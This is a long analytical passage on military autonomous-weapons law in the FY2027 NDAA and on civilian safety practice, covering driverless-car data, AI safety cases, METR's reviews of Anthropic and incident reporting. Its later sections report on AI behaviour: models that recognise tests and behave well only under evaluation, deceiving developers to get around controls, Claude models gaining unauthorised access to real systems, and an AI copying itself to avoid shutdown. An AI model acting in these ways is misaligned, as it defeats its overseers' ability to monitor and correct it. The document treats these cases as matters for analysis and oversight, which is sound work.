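The defence authorisation act is a convenient way to set military policy because Congress passes one every year. Relations with the Pentagon were already tense, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a 2027 draft that includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that these rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft.

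Under the draft, human operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send enough data for its controllers to monitor it, and keep a record of how it selected targets. The draft would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for verification, validation and testing.

Some of the draft's test language repeats the 2012 directive, such as the demand that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Putting these words into law would still matter because a defence secretary, who can rewrite a directive, cannot repeal an act of Congress. The draft does not directly address the directive's waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether those waivers would survive.

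The requirements are hard to meet in the situations that worry lawmakers most. A stand-alone bill in the U.S. Congress with similar wording would require fail-safes that allow manual control when a system is degraded, jammed or spoofed, but jamming often cuts the link through which a person would take control. The bill also qualifies its requirements. Operators must be able to intervene "when appropriate given system design", and the requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable". These qualifications may be needed to avoid forbidding many torpedoes, which nobody can recall after launch, but a manufacturer could use them to argue that its design makes intervention impracticable.

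The committee also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can reveal hazards before anyone is hurt. A unit that has one odd incident a year may blame bad luck, but a repository covering 100 such units would receive 100 reports a year and could show that 60 of the incidents followed the same software update. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, which is less likely if their commanders expect to be punished.

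The draft also prohibits using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which the draft does not do. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

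The House draft was looser, with fewer requirements for the design of the weapon. It gave the department a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after an accident.

The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debating it received 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers still produced a final text, which the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). As of 9 December, it had not yet become law. Its spending matches the president's main request (Carter, *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, 2026).

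The table compares the Senate committee's proposals with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the committee's proposals, and the Arms Control Association describes them.

| Senate committee's proposal, June | Final text, December |
|---|---|
| An improved alternative test pathway for selected programmes | Includes a section with the same title |
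| Supervision, intervention and fail-safe mechanisms | Unconfirmed |
| Test criteria for autonomous weapons | Unconfirmed |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Unconfirmed; a "test and evaluation repository" is something else |
| A robotics and autonomous systems command | Unconfirmed |

The repository in the final text appears to come from the House draft rather than the Senate's. In that draft, the House Armed Services Committee describes a central list of places that could test weapons, such as university and company facilities. Such a list may help programmes find a test range sooner, but it would not record what went wrong in tests there.

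The Senate put its rules on human oversight in the part of its bill on cyber matters and AI, so their absence from the final text's research and testing title doesn't show that negotiators dropped them. That title includes new sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on the deputy directors and annual reports of the operational test office. Congress can evidently make the use of a machine depend on test results, since another section bars trainee pilots from flying the T-7 jet until testing and corrective actions are complete.

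### Speed against testing

The argument for speed is that an opponent will not wait. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said the task force would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was changing quickly. A delay that protects troops from a counter-drone weapon's faults also leaves them exposed to the enemy's drones.

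The argument has some force even when testing catches real faults. Suppose that a drone update stays useful for eight weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure. Six weeks of testing would leave two weeks of use, and two weeks of testing would leave six. Let $q$ be the chance that the update has a fault that makes it useless, and that only the longer test would have caught and corrected. The shorter test gives more useful weeks on average if

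$$6(1-q) > 2, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Even if half of all hurried updates were useless, the force would get three useful weeks on average instead of two. (The numbers are invented.)

But this calculation counts a failure only as a wasted update. A fault that makes a weapon attack its own side, or disables every copy during an enemy assault, does much more harm than the loss of a few weeks of use. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest for cheap, unarmed machines that endanger little besides themselves, and weakest for weapons that choose targets near friendly troops or civilians and for software that a whole fleet shares.

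It is also unclear how much time less testing would save. In 2011 the operational test office studied delayed weapons programmes and found that problems discovered in tests had caused far more delays than the tests themselves. The office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, because skipping a test leaves any fault in place, and engineers may have to correct it later in thousands of machines instead of a few.

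Systems that fail in combat can also lose their users' trust, and delivering a system early has no benefit if soldiers won't use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that American small drones had a poor reputation in Ukraine, where Russian jamming defeated many of them, and that Ukrainian forces turned to cheaper Chinese drones. In 2025 it reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024, after some crashed and missed their targets.

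Both sides can cite the Ukrainian experience. Jamming changed faster than some manufacturers updated their products, which supports the case for quicker development. More realistic trials against jamming might have revealed the drones' weakness before they reached the front. The evidence comes from press accounts of particular products, which do not show how often well-tested drones fail in the same conditions.

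Testing in short, repeated rounds could partly address both concerns. Manual 5000.101 already requires tests to "keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and to continue after a system enters service. Doing this for weekly or monthly updates requires automated tools, access to the developers' data and enough skilled testers, so a large cut to the test office is hard to reconcile with the goal of moving faster safely. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the 2027 act. However, a law that ignores how long testers need could lead to long delays or routine waivers.

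Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters in practice because a weapon classed as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review. A drone that proposes ten targets and attacks the ones an operator taps on a screen would be semi-autonomous, even if the operator could not check what the software had labelled as a tank.

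### Britain, NATO and China

The UK relies more on named individuals. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which sets mandatory rules for AI across the ministry's work, from weapons to administration. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life. This makes it easier to tell who accepted a risk. The US manual gives more detail about test data and keeping some of it from developers.

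The UK's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. This phrase is about as flexible as the American one, and for the same reason. The Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for military equipment in general. The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006 had a safety case, so meeting this requirement is weak evidence that equipment is safe.

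NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. They resemble the five American principles, and the shared vocabulary makes it easier for allies to compare their systems. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board to turn the principles into practical standards, including a certification scheme. But member countries own nearly all of NATO's weapons and each decides how to test its own, so a drone approved in one country may have passed much harder tests than a similar drone approved in another.

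China has set out its position mainly in diplomatic papers. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 paper to the United Nations talks on such weapons described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to meet this definition, so one with a working off switch would fall outside it, as would one that never learns after it is built. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would restrict armies very little.

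The same paper says that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the US directive, because a submerged drone that has lost contact with its operators could not comply. China has published no known counterpart to Manual 5000.101 that sets out who must test whether a weapon can be suspended or what happens if it can't. Outsiders can compare China's stated position with those of other countries, but they have almost no way to check whether its armed forces follow it.

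## What has civilian AI safety taken from this work?

Outsiders can check far more about a driverless taxi than about a military drone, because US regulators collect and publish crash reports. They can also trace fairly easily what civilian engineers have borrowed, because standards for cars and aircraft usually name the older methods they adapt. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, share many terms with safety engineers but took some of their main ideas from elsewhere.

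### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety electronics. Both deal with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a crashed program, but not with hazards that arise when every part works as designed, such as a car's camera failing to make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that come from a weakness in the specification or the technology, or from misuse that designers could have foreseen. The tracking software in Uber's Tempe car had a weakness of this kind. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios into four groups by whether each is known or unknown, and hazardous or harmless. They redesign the car to deal with the known hazards,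 and use road tests and simulation to look for unknown ones.

The annexes of ISO 21448 include an example of STPA, the method that starts from unsafe commands, so this borrowing is documented. The standard adds numerical targets, which STPA lacks, to help engineers decide when to stop testing.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard borrows the safety case, an assurance case about safety, which British regulators required for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. It adds long lists of hazards and pitfalls that anyone writing a case has to consider. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is in service. If designers claim that their software loses track of a pedestrian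 in at most one encounter in 10,000, the actual rate has to be measured across the fleet. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators match the amount of checking to the severity of a failure. For conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to code and tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended this practice to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". Under this approach, engineers also trace requirements to the training data and show that the data represent the operating conditions. They check the model after training and again on the aircraft's computer, where coarser rounding could change its outputs.

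EASA took its term for operating conditions, "operational design domain", from the car industry's SAE J3016 standard. For cars, the term describes where a driving system may operate. EASA applies it to a single AI component, so the domain for a camera-based landing aid might specify the runway markings, the approach angle and the amount of haze.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous AI for later. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap in 2024 that separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI fits existing approval methods much better because the component that flies is the one engineers tested. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses. It also advises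 engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, since responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

Learning assurance doesn't close the largest gap between machine learning and aviation safety. It can show that engineers built a model carefully, but not that the model will have fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the most evidence from everyday use. Most of the usable data come from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because other US operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

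Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

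Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Two of them had earlier co-written guidance on such comparisons with Waymo staff. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported, so Teoh and colleagues read every company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded 78 per cent of 736 crashes as too minor. The table shows their results for Waymo from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

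| Per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower, possibly by chance |
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | Too few to tell |

The Waymo column covers about 50 million miles and 64 crashes, only three of them with cyclists. The overall difference is too large to be due to chance, but the injury comparison favors Waymo partly because nearly half of its cars that crashed were empty, leaving fewer people to be hurt.

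Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. If crashes with an empty Waymo had done so at the same rate, Waymo would have had about 0.58 such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.68 for human drivers, counted the same way. By this rough estimate, Waymo's rate would still be about 65 per cent lower, so empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

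The data are much weaker on deaths. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would also have none about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but crashes caused by other drivers also count, so even a faultless fleet would eventually be involved in a fatal one.

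Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the cars they studied, and note that having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that were possibly serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

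### Frameworks and thresholds for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model may write code and answer medical questions. Several practices for managing its risks resemble those of system safety but have different origins.

| Practice | Documented source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST | The general risk standard ISO 31000, with advice to learn from safety in transport and healthcare | Covers privacy and fairness as well as physical harm |
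| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (2023) | US biosafety levels for laboratories | The level depends on what a model can do, not on which microbe a laboratory handles |
| Safety cases for AI models (from 2024) | Safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power | The case covers a model with many uses instead of one machine with one use |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means describing the context and the possible harms, much like identifying hazards under MIL-STD-882E. Measuring and managing correspond roughly to assessing risks and applying controls. But the framework is voluntary and does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a company can follow it and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

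Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set capability thresholds. For instance, they test whether a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it could. Like a chemical's toxicity rating, the result indicates how carefully to handle the model, but not how likely an accident is.

Civilian AI safety has borrowed most explicitly from this work in its use of safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt at such a case for models already in use, and concludes that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through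 their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as an assurance case. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) breaks the argument into eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about. The report also lists reasons for doubt, much like an assurance case's defeaters.

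Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

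In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, METR accepted the argument from inability but not the arguments from control or trust. An argument from inability holds that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. It can be sound even if the model has other flaws, but it stops holding as models improve, and those flaws then have to be reassessed.

Unlike a boat, a misaligned model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave as well as an aligned one. If so, a pass provides almost no evidence about whether it is aligned, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

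METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the February 2026 edition, in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR thought this edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if informed people cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it.

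These reviews provide some of the outside criticism that Bloomfield and Rushby want for assurance cases, but the reviewers depend on the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cannot keep a model off the market, whereas an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft.

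METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of checking each model once, at release. Anthropic's experience supports this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. A check at release would not reveal a safeguard that stopped working later.

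### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism". They argue that developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its methods with weaker ones, and that military buyers may mistake the result for compliance with established standards.

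Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found quantitative risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths per million people a year and a design target of 0.1. (The passage they quote also gives the target as $10^{-8}$ per person, which would be 0.01 per million.) Starr thought engineers in a democracy should calculate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now both calculate the risks and decide which to accept.

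They also argue that developers misuse safety cases. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a robustness target "based on a safety case". Traditionally, the target is set first, from a judgement about tolerable risk, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. A company that derives the target from its own safety case could end up with one it already meets. A claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" can't be checked until someone defines a catastrophe and specifies how improbable it has to be.

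By contrast, safety integrity levels limit how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. A level 2 function may fail at most once in 100 demands, and a level 4 function at most once in 10,000.

The criticism of the missing numbers is sound, but the history is more mixed than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The probability limits for nuclear weapons accidents and the one-in-a-million threshold in an earlier edition of MIL-STD-882 did not come from broad public debate, and Directive 3000.09 and UL 4600 set no maximum failure rate. AI developers are therefore not alone in leaving out a number, although they have more freedom than a weapons programme to choose their own method and judge the result.

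Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed operating conditions, so it has no single failure rate to compare with a threshold. As an invented example, suppose that a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10 million ordinary conversations and in one of every 100 conversations with a skilled attacker. If one conversation in 100,000 is with such an attacker, the overall rate is about two in 10 million. If those conversations become ten times as common, the rate rises to about 11 in 10 million, although the model is unchanged. For a catastrophe that has never happened, developers have no record from which to estimate a rate.

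Khlaaf and Myers West regard this as a reason not to certify general safety. They note that aviation authorities approve a particular design for stated conditions and do not certify "generic" vehicles. Their argument is convincing when someone puts a model into a drone or a targeting system, because the buyer can state the conditions and test the complete system. It is less convincing for a stolen model, or for one that millions of people use for their own purposes.

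Developers could set numerical targets for individual safeguards. Suppose a monitor has to stop an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, from copying secret files. Testers could support a level 2 claim by showing that the monitor blocks about 300 attempts in a row, and a level 4 claim by showing that it blocks about 30,000. Software can run that many trials cheaply. The result would hold only for the kinds of attempt tested.

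### Reporting incidents

Civilian regulators have gone further than armed forces in making companies report failures publicly. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required reports of certain crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. At first these included almost any physical contact, but in June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold for reporting. The change makes comparisons with human drivers easier but excludes minor incidents that might have revealed a hazard early.

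Incident reports are useful only if they are complete. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a way to reach a safe state, but in STPA's terms this was a command given when it was harmful. NHTSA later took action against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully.

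California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends incident reporting to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's parameters without permission, if it results in death or injury
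- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three are mishaps, because they have to be reported only if harm occurs, while the fourth is a hazard. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

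Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes events that probably fall outside California's definition. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic mentions no injuries. It made the incidents public and notified the affected organisations.

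The same outside company had built all four tests, so its mistake defeated the same barrier repeatedly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. A second search, of 481 million, found no others as serious, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct in its own transcripts, the same weakness could affect both the original behaviour and the search.

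### Two meanings of "loss of control"

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and the phrase has an older meaning in vehicle safety. A driver loses control when the car no longer follows the path they are steering, as in a skid. Engineers can measure this. US rules for electronic stability control require a test in which the car swerves sharply. One second after the steering ends, the car's rate of turn must be no more than 35 per cent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20 per cent.

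In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that people have lost authority over the machine. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Unlike a skidding car, which has lost its grip on the road, an AI that copies itself to another company's servers to avoid being shut down may have no technical fault and be doing exactly what its software directs.

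*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a scale that grades events by severity and duration. The scale runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, from which people cannot recover. Scharre's damage potential for weapons similarly combines the harm a failure does with the time until someone corrects it. Apollo built its scale from a review of writing about AI, so it probably arrived at this combination independently.

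Apollo also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have the means to cause a severe loss of control and need only a trigger. System safety engineers would call this a hazard. Apollo proposes controls that are also familiar from system safety, such as limits on where people deploy an AI, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. Engineers can apply these limits, like a geofence, without first determining the model's goals.

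Neither RAND's definition of loss of control nor Apollo's has a pass mark like the one for a skidding car. If an AI agent running a warehouse ignored a stop command for ten seconds, injured a worker and then obeyed, a lawyer could call that a brief loss of control or an ordinary malfunction. Under SB 53, whether the developer has to report the incident could depend on that classification.
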